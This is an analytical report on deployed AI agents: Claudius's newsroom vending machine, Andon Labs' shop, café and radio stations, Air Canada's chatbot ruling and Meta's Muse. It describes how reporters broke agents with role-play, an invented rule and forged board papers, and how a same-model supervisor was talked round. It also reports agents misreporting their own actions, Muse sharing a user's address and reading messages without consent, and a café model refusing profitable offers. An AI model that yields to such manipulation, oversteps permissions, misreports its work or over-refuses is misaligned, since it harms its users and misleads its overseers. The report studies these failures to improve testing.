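With only a handful of people in the Slack channel, the first version refused to order a PlayStation 5, cigarettes or underwear. Then Stern let in the rest of the newsroom. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told the agent that it was breaking a company rule he had made up and demanded that it stop charging.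 The agent set every price to zero.

Around the same time, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. It had started with $1,000 and was by then more than $1,000 in the red. The article's headline gives the loss as only hundreds of dollars, possibly because the newsroom sent the PlayStation back.

Human approval did not prevent these purchases. Stern, who approved the orders, was also writing about the experiment and so had little reason to stop an absurd one. In the MacBook case, Andon Labs had handled approval itself and had its own money to lose.

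After a week the newsroom got the second version. At first it refused both price cuts and special requests. Then Long posted forged papers in which a board of directors suspended the supervisor's authority and ended all sales for profit. Claudius correctly warned the supervisor of an apparent fraud, and the supervisor rightly demanded confirmation from a board member. But after the two agents discussed it further, the supervisor accepted the forged decision, and everything was free again.

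The second version was therefore harder to break, because breaking it took forged documents, while a made-up rule had been enough for the first. Once broken, though, it lost just as much control over its prices as the first had.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to the *Journal* that the agent may have malfunctioned because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. As instructions and conversations accumulate, a model can more easily lose track of its goals. This explanation fits Long's first attack and what Backlund saw among Anthropic's staff. Tricks of one or two messages usually failed on the staff's agent, but Backlund recalls that a story built up over ten messages or more always worked. The explanation fits Barry's invented rule less well, unless the accumulated text had already impaired the agent by then.

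Claudius also failed in the newsroom when nobody was trying to make it fail. Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash because Claudius had told her it had left some there.

### Why a second agent on the same model did not help

Anthropic says the supervisor was weak because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Suppose a shopkeeper accepts one bad request in five. If the supervisor also accepts one in five, but its errors are independent of the shopkeeper's, only one bad request in 25 gets past both. If the supervisor errs on exactly the same requests, one in five still gets through, the same as with no supervisor.

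In later experiments, agents on the same model did tend to act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. The identical names were harmless, but Anthropic expects bad decisions to repeat in the same way.

Discussion between agents does not reliably fix this. In another of these experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups running on most of the models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases.

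Claudius and its supervisor, Seymour Cash, wore each other down in much the same way. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash started out strict about profit margins but allowed exceptions when Claudius argued that a customer was in a difficult situation. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the same view. They sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting into what they called "eternal transcendence".

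Petersson hypothesizes that both agents were still helpful assistants despite their instructions, and that when they talked for hours, their own words filled the context and crowded out the business. If so, stricter instructions for the supervisor could only delay the problem. Andon Labs had already told the supervisor to put profit above everything.

A supervisor that could not be persuaded would have been more useful against the forged papers. For example, the checkout software could have blocked any price below cost until someone at Andon Labs lifted the limit. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which designed and sold custom clothing and did not supervise anyone. Clothius reduced Claudius's workload, and many of its products made a decent profit.

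The problem may also be shrinking as models improve. In the experiment with scattered facts, groups running on the newer Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Backlund says with a more recent Sonnet model, the shop's two agents have divided the work sensibly, with the supervisor running new projects and Claudius serving customers. Claudius also quotes better prices, so it has less need for a supervisor to correct them.

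### What else changed between the office and the newsroom

Anthropic's staff found the first version's weakness for discounts and giveaways before the journalists did. Anthropic published the finding in June, five months before the newsroom received that agent.

The attack on the second version also exploited a known weakness, though Long's forged papers were a new way to do it. Anthropic's staff had already put a human in the supervisor's post with a false claim about votes. Andon Labs had also reported in August that an agent had created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. Anthropic therefore knew that people could talk these agents into accepting a false authority, and it chose not to add special defences.

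The newsroom test did show how badly the agent could fail. The second version had mostly stayed profitable among Anthropic's employees, but the journalists got it to give everything away within about two weeks. One possible reason is the audience, since the reporters were new to the experiment and a ruined shop made a better story than a well-run one.

Some people in the office also protected the shop. Employees told the agents about the onion law and the minimum wage, and Andon Labs found that its staff or a friendly customer could correct an agent by reminding it about profit. After one agent offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, a question about its finances led it to cancel the orders. The *Journal*'s article doesn't mention any reporter who helped the agent in this way. An agent may be at greater risk in a crowd where no one corrects it, even if the attacks are no cleverer.

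But the setting changed along with the audience. The newsroom's agent ran a new shop with its own balance and history and different purchasing rules, and each version ran there only once. The best evidence that the number of people mattered comes from the newsroom, where the same agent was strict with a handful of users but gave in after the channel opened to nearly 70. Its history was also growing longer as more people joined, so either change could have made it less strict.

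Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often the public product would fail. But the missing guardrails might not have prevented the shop's failure, since there is no particular reason to expect safeguards against dangerous content to stop an agent from giving away snacks.

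Neither audience was typical of the public. In their interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson suggested that AI researchers were so eager to fool the agent that the simulation might be the more realistic test. Backlund replied that people will mess with any agent they can chat to. Petersson agreed, but said that customers who did not know an AI ran the machine would behave more like simulated customers. On that view, the pilots are informative mainly about agents that customers can talk to, rather than ones that only set prices and reorder stock.

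Both models are also out of date. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) describes a second press trial, in which about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* dealt with Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent meant to buy supplies for a conference. The journalists immediately tried to break it, and it refused to order firearms, marijuana and edible insects. It also rejected a letter that one editor had used Claude to forge on a hotel's letterhead, which named senior colleagues and declared the request official.

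This looks like progress against false authority, although one forged letter is a weaker attack than Long's campaign, and requests for firearms are easier to refuse than requests for free snacks. Vendo did fail when dozens of requests arrived at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had never made. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent does very well with one task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

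Petersson also told Lichtenberg that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that a human could now hardly do much better. Petersson sells this kind of work, so the remark calls for some skepticism, but it is consistent with the direction of Anthropic's own figures.

### Which failures had the tests missed?

The failures fall under different meanings of "missed", and some fit only loosely.

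| Failure | Meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts and free goods in the first shop | Nobody had tested for it | Simulated customers could not bargain |
| The claim to be a person | Underestimated, at most | Simulated runs had already gone off the rails |
| The first version's giveaways in the newsroom | Found and left unfixed | Anthropic had published the weakness |
| The supervisor's surrender to a false board | Mostly found and left unfixed | Staff had already installed a false chief executive |
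| MacBooks for $5 | Partly the system around the model | Slack showed the agent names that anyone could copy |
| Vendo's lost orders | Underestimated | Parallel requests had already caused trouble at Anthropic |
| The invented tool and pricing staff | Unclear | Only OpenAI's test records could settle it |

The first shop's discounts are the clearest case of something the laboratory had left out. If the simulation had let customers speak, one tester playing a customer and asking for a discount could have found the problem in an afternoon, without an office full of people. The demand for tungsten cubes better shows what the staff contributed, because a tester would have had no reason to write a script in which many employees wanted metal cubes they had no use for.

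Leaving a known fault in place was reasonable in the newsroom because the point was to watch the agent fail, and only snacks and a games console were at risk. Doing so would be much harder to defend if the agent handled customers' savings.

Vendo's overload had a precedent at Anthropic, where a single agent had struggled to switch between about ten Slack conversations at a time. Andon Labs had responded by running several branches of that agent in parallel, but the *Fortune* trial showed that overload was still possible. A laboratory could measure it with a simple test that sends an agent ten, then fifty, then a hundred ordinary orders at once, with no attacker involved.

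It is hard to blame the scaffold alone for the MacBook case. Any model would have mistaken the impostor for an employee, because their profiles looked identical to it. But a sensible shopkeeper would have questioned an instruction to sell a laptop for $5 even if it had come from Andon Labs. Showing the agent each user's unique account number would fix the identification problem but not the agent's failure to question the price.

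## AI-run shops, a café and radio stations open to the public

Anthropic's employees and the journalists knew their vending machines were experiments, and many tried to break them. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and four internet radio stations to the public. Strangers exploited the agents, most visibly on the radio, but much of the reported trouble in the shop and the café came from mistakes that nobody had provoked.

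### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in April 2026 in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and handed the premises to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist (2026), Luna had a corporate credit card and had to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. It found painters, chose the stock and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, *Fortune* (2026) reports, so they won't lose wages if Luna makes a bad decision. Luna had the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work.

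Customers have to buy from the agent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGATE, who took a can of Olipop soda to the counter in September. The clerk was not allowed to sell it, so the reporter had to pick up a telephone and order from Luna, which replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

The shop has sold little. Good Morning America reported early on that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken in $2,000. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* put the loss at around $13,000, the difference between those figures, which apparently leaves out the rent of $7,500 a month. By September, screens in the shop showed that $60,000 of the initial $100,000 was left. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and two full-time wages would add a good deal more, so Andon Labs has probably lost more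 than the $40,000 that the screens implied.

Luna calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even. If that figure refers to sales, and half the price of each item goes to the supplier, the shop would keep about $7,500 a month, which would cover only the rent.

SFGATE's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The shop stocked board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. When *IEEE Spectrum* visited, two people had come in during the clerk's first hour. They bought nothing and left with free pins and stickers.

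### The café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened on 18 April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a budget of about $21,000. According to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. It set up electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also advertised for baristas and interviewed them by telephone. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the two people Mona hired, thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April. The baristas make and serve the coffee and get their instructions over Slack.

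Unlike the shop, the café had customers. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimates 50 to 80 a day and sales of about $5,700 in the first two weeks. Less than $5,000 of the budget was left by then.

Landymore's headline says Mona was "inexorably" driving the café out of business, and the article attributes this to needless supplies. Qahwa World says most of the money went on one-time setup costs. That is more plausible, because a few thousand gloves and napkins would cost a few hundred dollars. Two weeks of accounts are too little to show whether the café would cover its costs once it had bought its equipment.

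### Four radio stations

Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (a model from Elon Musk's xAI) each a radio station, $20 to start with, and an instruction to develop a personality and turn a profit. Each agent could buy songs, plan the schedule, speak on air, search for news, answer listeners, sell sponsorships and manage the money. The agents broadcast to their audiences without a human presenter or producer. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, summarizes what Andon Labs has published about the stations.

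The stations broadcast for months to almost nobody. After Andon Labs publicized them in May, thousands of listeners arrived, and the firm added a telephone line. These were the results from the public launch on 14 May to early July:

| Model | Listening hours | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | $0.24 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | $0.20 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | $0.14 |
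| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | $0.21 |

The agents could also write software, buy advertising and email potential sponsors, but they mostly spent their income on more songs. At one point, Claude tried to stop broadcasting. Grok kept getting stuck in loops, and its station eventually got so bad that Andon Labs paused it.

### Losses that users caused

Users got a 99% discount out of one of Andon Labs' agents, and a single email got spending approved. On the radio, after a listener paid Grok one dollar, the agent treated them as a major sponsor and named them on air 131 times. Listeners also coaxed Gemini into changing languages and, once, into broadcasting a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologized.

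These tricks took much less work than the *Journal*'s long first attack. They are also easier to attribute to the audience than the newsroom's results were, because the stations had run for months without strangers, using the same basic tools apart from the telephone, and the manipulation began after listeners arrived.

Ordinary software could have prevented some of the losses. A price floor would have protected the newsroom's machine and blocked the 99% discount, and a payment system can hold every new expense until a second person confirms it. The marching song is harder to guard against because a station has to play songs its operator has never heard of, and a ban on requests would remove one of the reasons to listen. The station can apologize afterwards, but it can't take back a broadcast the way a shop can cancel an order.

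### Memory loss

Mona's purchases became the café's best-known failures. They included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. Mona sometimes ordered too much bread and sometimes missed the order deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

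Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, suspects that the agent repeats orders because of the model's limited context window. Each order, delivery note and message from a barista adds text to the agent's history. When the history gets too long, the oldest part drops out. If that part included an order for gloves, the agent buys gloves again the next time it considers what a café needs.

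This explains repeated purchases, such as the first-aid kits, better than it explains the eggs. An agent that remembered every order could still buy eggs if it had never checked what equipment the kitchen had. Choosing canned tomatoes for a fresh sandwich is poor judgement. Requiring the agent to check a stock database before each order would prevent some of these mistakes, as better records did in Anthropic's office, but not all of them.

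Luna also forgot a policy on staff lateness that it had written itself, Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before losing the job in August. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna issued repeated warnings and recommended the dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out, so headlines about an AI firing a human overstate the agent's role. SFGATE adds that the employee had also left their post and charged snacks to the shop's credit card. Most human managers would have acted sooner, so the agent's failure here was mainly slowness.

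Pandey attributes part of the delay to agents' difficulty acting without a direct prompt. A customer's call or a supplier's email prompts an agent to respond, but an employee's failure to turn up at nine o'clock does not. Unless the scaffold checks the time clock and sends an alert, the agent has to remember both the policy and to check the clock itself.

The agents also made false statements about their stock and about things they had supposedly done, like the office agent with its nonexistent login script. A language model can always produce a plausible reply, so gaps in the record do not stop it from answering.

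Staff hide some of these failures by working around them. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager who is flexible about time off. The shop's results therefore reflect both Luna's work and Carson's. Without sensible staff the agent would probably do worse, so a company that cut its staff after a successful pilot could see its results decline.

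Mistakes can also affect staff. Nova News reports that Mona messaged Grzelczak outside working hours. A simulated barista would have no time off to interrupt, so a test would have to measure this deliberately.

### Data that the agent's own decisions produce

One agent defended its opening hours by noting that it had no sales outside them, but it could not have had any while the business was closed.

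An agent running a shop that closes at six can't learn from its sales records whether to stay open later, because evening sales are zero whether ten more people a day would have come in or none. It has to try a few late evenings and see what happens. A human shopkeeper can also learn from things that never enter the sales records, such as people trying the locked door, but Luna knows only what its tools and staff report.

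The same applies to the stock. An agent running a shop that sells candles and board games can learn from sales which candles are most popular, but not how many passers-by wanted a sandwich. If it restocks whatever sold, its first guesses about what the neighbourhood wants can persist for months.

A related problem may explain why the radio agents drifted into repetition before they had an audience. With almost no listeners to respond to, most of the new text each agent read was its own. The phrases it used stayed in its history, which made it more likely to use them again. When listeners arrived, they gave the agents something else to react to, but some of them wanted to manipulate the agents.

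Backlund told Good Morning America that Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually but may lack "a strategic element". A large part of what it lacks is deliberate experimentation. To learn about evening demand, an agent has to pay someone to staff a shop that may be empty, even though nothing in its past sales suggests doing so.

Laboratory tests were more likely to find the memory failures than the mistaken reasoning about opening hours. The simulated vending machine also overflows the agent's memory, so repeated orders can occur there. But a vending machine never closes and has no kitchen or employees. Now that somebody has seen an agent make mistakes about opening hours, a tester could quite easily add them to the simulation.

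### A more cautious model at the café

Andon Labs later moved the café from Gemini 3.1 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The new model was harder to exploit, but it also refused offers that might have made money.

An agent can earn less by refusing too much, even when most of the offers it receives are bad. In a hypothetical example, a café gets ten unusual proposals. Nine are tricks that would cost it $20 each, and one is a genuine booking worth $300. An agent that accepts everything makes $120, while one that refuses everything makes nothing. If the tricks cost $50 each, accepting everything loses $150. Whether caution is more profitable depends on these numbers, which an operator rarely knows.

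Operators are also likely to notice the losses when an agent is too lenient and miss the losses when it is too strict. A 99% discount appears in the accounts and staff will talk about it, but a booking the agent turned down leaves at most an email, and nobody finds out what it would have been worth. An operator who corrects only the visible losses will keep making the agent stricter.

The switch from Gemini to GPT-5.5 was not a controlled comparison. Gemini ran the café during the launch, when news coverage drew curious visitors, some of whom had probably come to test the agent. GPT-5.5 took over after the publicity had faded, with suppliers, trained baristas and a working menu already in place. It may have been exploited less often partly because fewer people were trying, and the offers it refused may have been worse than those Gemini received.

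Publicity can fade quickly. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name 13 days after the San Francisco shop opened, says revenue was growing but novelty "brings people in once". Five months later, reporters found the shop nearly empty.

The radio stations allow a somewhat fairer comparison, since all four models broadcast over the same weeks with the same tools and starting money. Shimabukuro describes GPT as more restrained and less inclined to engage with listeners, while Claude often acknowledged individual listeners and developed a warmer style. GPT's station earned the least per listening hour and Claude's earned the most, which fits the idea that caution reduces revenue. But Grok, which sold 131 mentions for a dollar, had the smallest audience and the lowest total revenue, so being easy to persuade did not bring in much money either. With only one station per model,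 a few generous listeners could have changed the ranking.

### Research or advertising?

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) writes that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it, and admits that articles like his help that marketing. SFGATE's reporter also objects that Luna sells nothing people want and needs humans to approve its decisions, and that the experiment was not designed to produce proper results.

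Andon Labs gives several reasons for running these businesses. Vending machines had become too easy for the agents, according to *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, a summary of the firm's announcement. Hanna Petersson says the firm expects AI to employ people and wants to find out which ethical questions this raises before it becomes common. In *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, the firm says it wants to connect real deployments with research on controlling AI, and calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Its own practice is more cautious, since people reviewed the dismissal in San Francisco before it took effect.

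Andon Labs has, or will soon have, a product to sell. In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, so that other people could hand their companies over to agents. The firm says this will let it run many more experiments than it could manage alone. The shop also serves as a demonstration of Pion, although an unflattering one, because it displays its losses on the wall.

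A commercial motive doesn't make the egg and glove failures less real, but it does affect which failures the public hears about. An agent that orders 120 eggs with no stove to cook them on makes a better story than one that pays a supplier's invoice a week late. Such anecdotes show that a failure can happen, but they are a poor guide to which failures are common or expensive.

SFGATE's complaint about the design is harder to answer. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and the founders never expected this one to make much money. No human manager has run a similar shop with the same rent, budget and publicity, so nobody knows how much of the $40,000 a person would also have lost.

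## Customer-service and consumer agents in public use

Many visitors to Andon Labs' shop and café came to see an experiment, whereas someone who asks an airline's website about a refund wants the refund and acts on the answer. The damage a wrong answer can do depends on whether the system can also take actions. A chatbot that can only reply does harm when somebody believes it, and the company can still refuse to pay. An agent with tools can give away money or a home address before anyone has read what it wrote.

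### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page linked in the reply said the airline did not accept applications after travel.

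Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways, applied within a week, and was still asking for the difference in February. An Air Canada employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the bot. But the airline didn't refund the difference, and a year later the tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

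Moffatt did not trick or press the chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the bot, so nobody outside the company knows how it was built or tested. As the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out, it may not have used AI at all. A person typing the wrong rule into a script would have produced the same result. The case is therefore good evidence about testing but not about language models. A tester who asked whether customers could apply after flying, and then read the linked page, would have quickly found the error.

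### How a wrong answer becomes the company's debt

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot like any other page of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the website to trust.

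To establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada had to pay because the careless statement led Moffatt to buy flights at a price Moffatt would otherwise have refused, not because the chatbot's promise became a term of the ticket.

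The difference between a broken contract and a careless statement hardly matters to an honest customer, but it probably matters a great deal to someone who has tricked a bot. The people who talked an Andon Labs agent into selling MacBooks for $5 would have struggled to show that they reasonably believed the price was genuine. A company may therefore be able to refuse the absurd bargains that make headlines but still owe money for an ordinary mistake about a 90-day deadline.

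One small-claims decision does not settle the law elsewhere. But by mid-2026, courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay when chatbots filled gaps with invented answers that sounded like policy, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

A bot can also repeat its mistake to everyone who asks. If a thousand travellers had received the same answer as Moffatt and lost the same amount, Air Canada would have owed about C$650,000. Outsiders can't tell how many travellers received that answer, because few people will spend 15 months pursuing a few hundred dollars through a tribunal.

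Access to a human employee is only a partial remedy. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back. That should help customers who know the bot is failing them. But Moffatt had phoned an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying late, and Moffatt, who thought the chatbot had already answered that question, had no reason to ask.

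### Why tests for prohibited content pass these answers

A test for prohibited content checks for text that would be unacceptable almost anywhere, such as a slur or instructions for making a weapon. The chatbot's answer about the 90 days was polite, relevant and lawful, and it would have been correct at an airline with a different rule. Detecting the error requires a test that compares the answer with the company's own policy.

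*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) offers a way to classify such failures. Meng, who works for a technology company in Shenzhen, studied a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. It answers visitors in Mandarin, Cantonese and English through an animated figure, a loudspeaker and subtitles. Bystanders can therefore hear and read its replies, and may take them for the institution's official position.

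Such a system can cross three boundaries. It crosses the policy boundary if it takes sides on a sensitive public issue, the service boundary if it makes a promise or guarantee it has no authority to make, and the broadcast boundary if its reply is too emotional, provocative or misleading to display in public. Air Canada's chatbot crossed the service boundary, and Gemini crossed the broadcast boundary when its radio station played a Nazi marching song. Meng argues that many failures in public places depart slightly from the institution's role but contain nothing explicitly prohibited, though the study does not measure how many.

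An April 2026 test of the receptionist shows how a good average can hide bad answers. The receptionist answered 27 prepared questions in each of its three languages, covering nine topics in neutral, mild and emotionally charged versions. A language model then graded the 81 answers on eight criteria, with up to three points per criterion, and gave each answer a risk label.

The answers averaged 23.15 out of 24, and 80 received the label "excellent". But four scored below 20, and the three worst of these were also labelled "excellent". The reply to one charged question scored 24 in English, 23 in Mandarin and 15 in Cantonese. The grader still gave every answer full marks for consistency between languages, because it received only one answer at a time and could not compare them.

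People had not yet checked these grades, so some of the low scores may be the grader's mistakes. The questions also came from the testers, and real visitors might ask about different things.

The grading can also miss improper promises. Most of the eight criteria concern tact, such as whether the receptionist lectures the visitor, inflames a conflict or presents only one side. None directly covers whether it has promised something it should not have, though factual accuracy comes closest. If the receptionist wrongly told a visitor that the bank would waive a fee, the answer could get no points for accuracy and full marks for everything else. It would then score 21, above the cutoff of 20 for sending low-scoring answers to a human reviewer.

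A three-point gap between languages also triggers a review, so comparing them would catch this mistake if the other two answers were right. If the receptionist made the same false promise in all three languages, there would be no gap, and the risk label would be the only automatic check left. That label had passed the three worst answers in the study.

Customer-service benchmarks can miss false promises for a different reason. τ-Bench, for instance, compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that rightly leaves a booking unchanged could pass even if it told the customer that a refund is on its way. A company could close both gaps by having a checker compare every amount, deadline and exception its bot mentions with the written policy. The checker would fail the whole answer for a single false promise, even if the rest is courteous.

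### A buyer at the door

The most instructive recent failures come from agents that work for consumers. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can act across a user's apps. Sataua (2026) explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that such agents run in a loop, so they can take further steps while the user is doing something else.

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse agreed to sell his computer keyboard at a low price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened next, based on a screenshot of Muse's own account. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 he got the reply "Yep I'm here!", although Robb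 was not available and knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left 11 minutes later and gave Robb a negative rating.

The exact times are uncertain because agents often misreport what they have done. There is little doubt that the buyer came, since Robb and the buyer later made amends. The main dispute is over permission. David Singleton of the Muse team said that in earlier reports of this kind, Muse had always turned out to have followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, notes that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority Robb had already given it. Meta's logs and Robb's exact instructions would probably settle the question.

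This sale might well have counted as a success in a simulated marketplace, because the agent found a buyer, agreed on a price, arranged a time and answered messages promptly. It went wrong because Robb was a real person, who might be out that evening or might not want a stranger to know where he lived. To detect the problem, a test would have to include the seller's whereabouts and wishes, as well as a buyer who turns up.

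Another person acted on the false reply, just as someone had acted on Air Canada's false rule. The tribunal made Air Canada pay, and the company had chosen its chatbot and could have tested it. Robb, however, got the negative rating even though he had no practical way to test Muse against every kind of buyer. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky" when an agent spends its user's money by mistake.

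Robb told Muse never to agree to another pickup without checking with him. That instruction is sensible, but it works only if the agent remembers and applies it. The agents running Andon Labs' shop and café did not always do so with their own rules and orders. Software outside the model could enforce the rule more reliably, for example by holding any message that contains the user's address until the user approves it.

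### Bank balances and a message from a sister

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees using Muse complained of messages about a childcare request they had not made and products they had not ordered. One employee was using Muse to get weather and tide information for fishing when it told him that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared he was seeing someone else's accounts.

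Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The employee did not recall giving the agent access to other apps.

Both messages looked like leaks of private data to the people who received them, but they had different causes. Ma (2026) reports in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation'* that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team blamed the bank balances on built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. According to this explanation, the agent made something up when one of these prompts triggered it, and it tended to choose uncomfortable subjects such as money and security, so the balances did not belong to anyone.

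The sister's message was real. Encryption protects a message as it travels between phones, but the receiving phone can display the text in a notification, where an app with access to notifications can read it. A colleague found that Muse had this access by default on Android. Meta's spokesperson said users must opt in. Both could be sincere, since people often approve a permission during setup without understanding what it covers.

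No data leaks when an agent invents a balance, and Meta can stop such messages by changing the prompts. Data that an agent has actually read is harder to deal with, because users can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua.

The posts are weak evidence of what customers experienced, because they came from staff, and Meta says employees use different versions of Muse from the public's, with some functions unavailable elsewhere. They also show staff testing working as intended, though two months after the public launch. The employees could post a complaint and get an explanation from somebody who worked on the system. An ordinary user who received what looked like a stranger's bank balance would have found it much harder to learn that the figure was invented.

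People outside the company have complained too. TechRadar's *Meta Muse AI caught snooping through messages without permission* reports that the agent read a writer's texts without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing.

*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta calls the mishaps isolated incidents. Isolated incidents can still add up in a product as popular as Muse, which people had downloaded more than 10 million times by November. If each download were one user, a fault that affected one user in 100,000 would reach about 100 people, and a staff trial with 1,000 participants would almost certainly miss it.

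OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, have had a less eventful start. They run on the model GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI says they can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) describes how they stumbled in a live demonstration, but a poor demonstration is little guide to how an agent will treat its users' data.

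A lack of complaints about Dots would not show that they are safer than Muse. The number of complaints depends on how long an agent has been available and how many people use it, and OpenAI unveiled Dots only at the end of September 2026, after Muse's launch.

Other companies have restricted agents without waiting for more evidence. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let agents into customers' accounts, Ma reports, and Amazon blocks Muse from shopping on its site.

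### Model failures or careless integrations?

A defender of the models could say that in most of these failures the language model worked as intended, but somebody carelessly connected it to the wrong data, gave it too many permissions or wrote it a bad prompt. The objection can be checked by asking what a test of the model alone, with no company documents, tools or built-in prompts, could have found.

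| Failure | Could a test of the model alone have caught it? | A test of the whole system that could have |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's false deadline | No; the right answer depends on the airline's rules | Compare each reply with the page it links to |
| Robb's address | Partly; a tester could see whether the model gives a buyer an address without asking the owner | Simulate a sale whose owner has not approved a pickup |
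| "Yep I'm here!" | Only if the model wrote it; Muse called it an auto-reply | Have the buyer arrive while the owner is out |
| Invented bank balances | Partly; a tester could see whether the model makes up news when it has none | Run the built-in prompts on accounts with no banking data |
| The Signal reminder | No; it depended on the phone's permissions | Install the app on a new phone and list what it can read |

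The objection is right about the Signal reminder. Any model with access to the notifications could have read the message, and reminding someone to answer their sister is what a personal assistant is for. The problem was how Muse got that access, which a more capable model would not have fixed.

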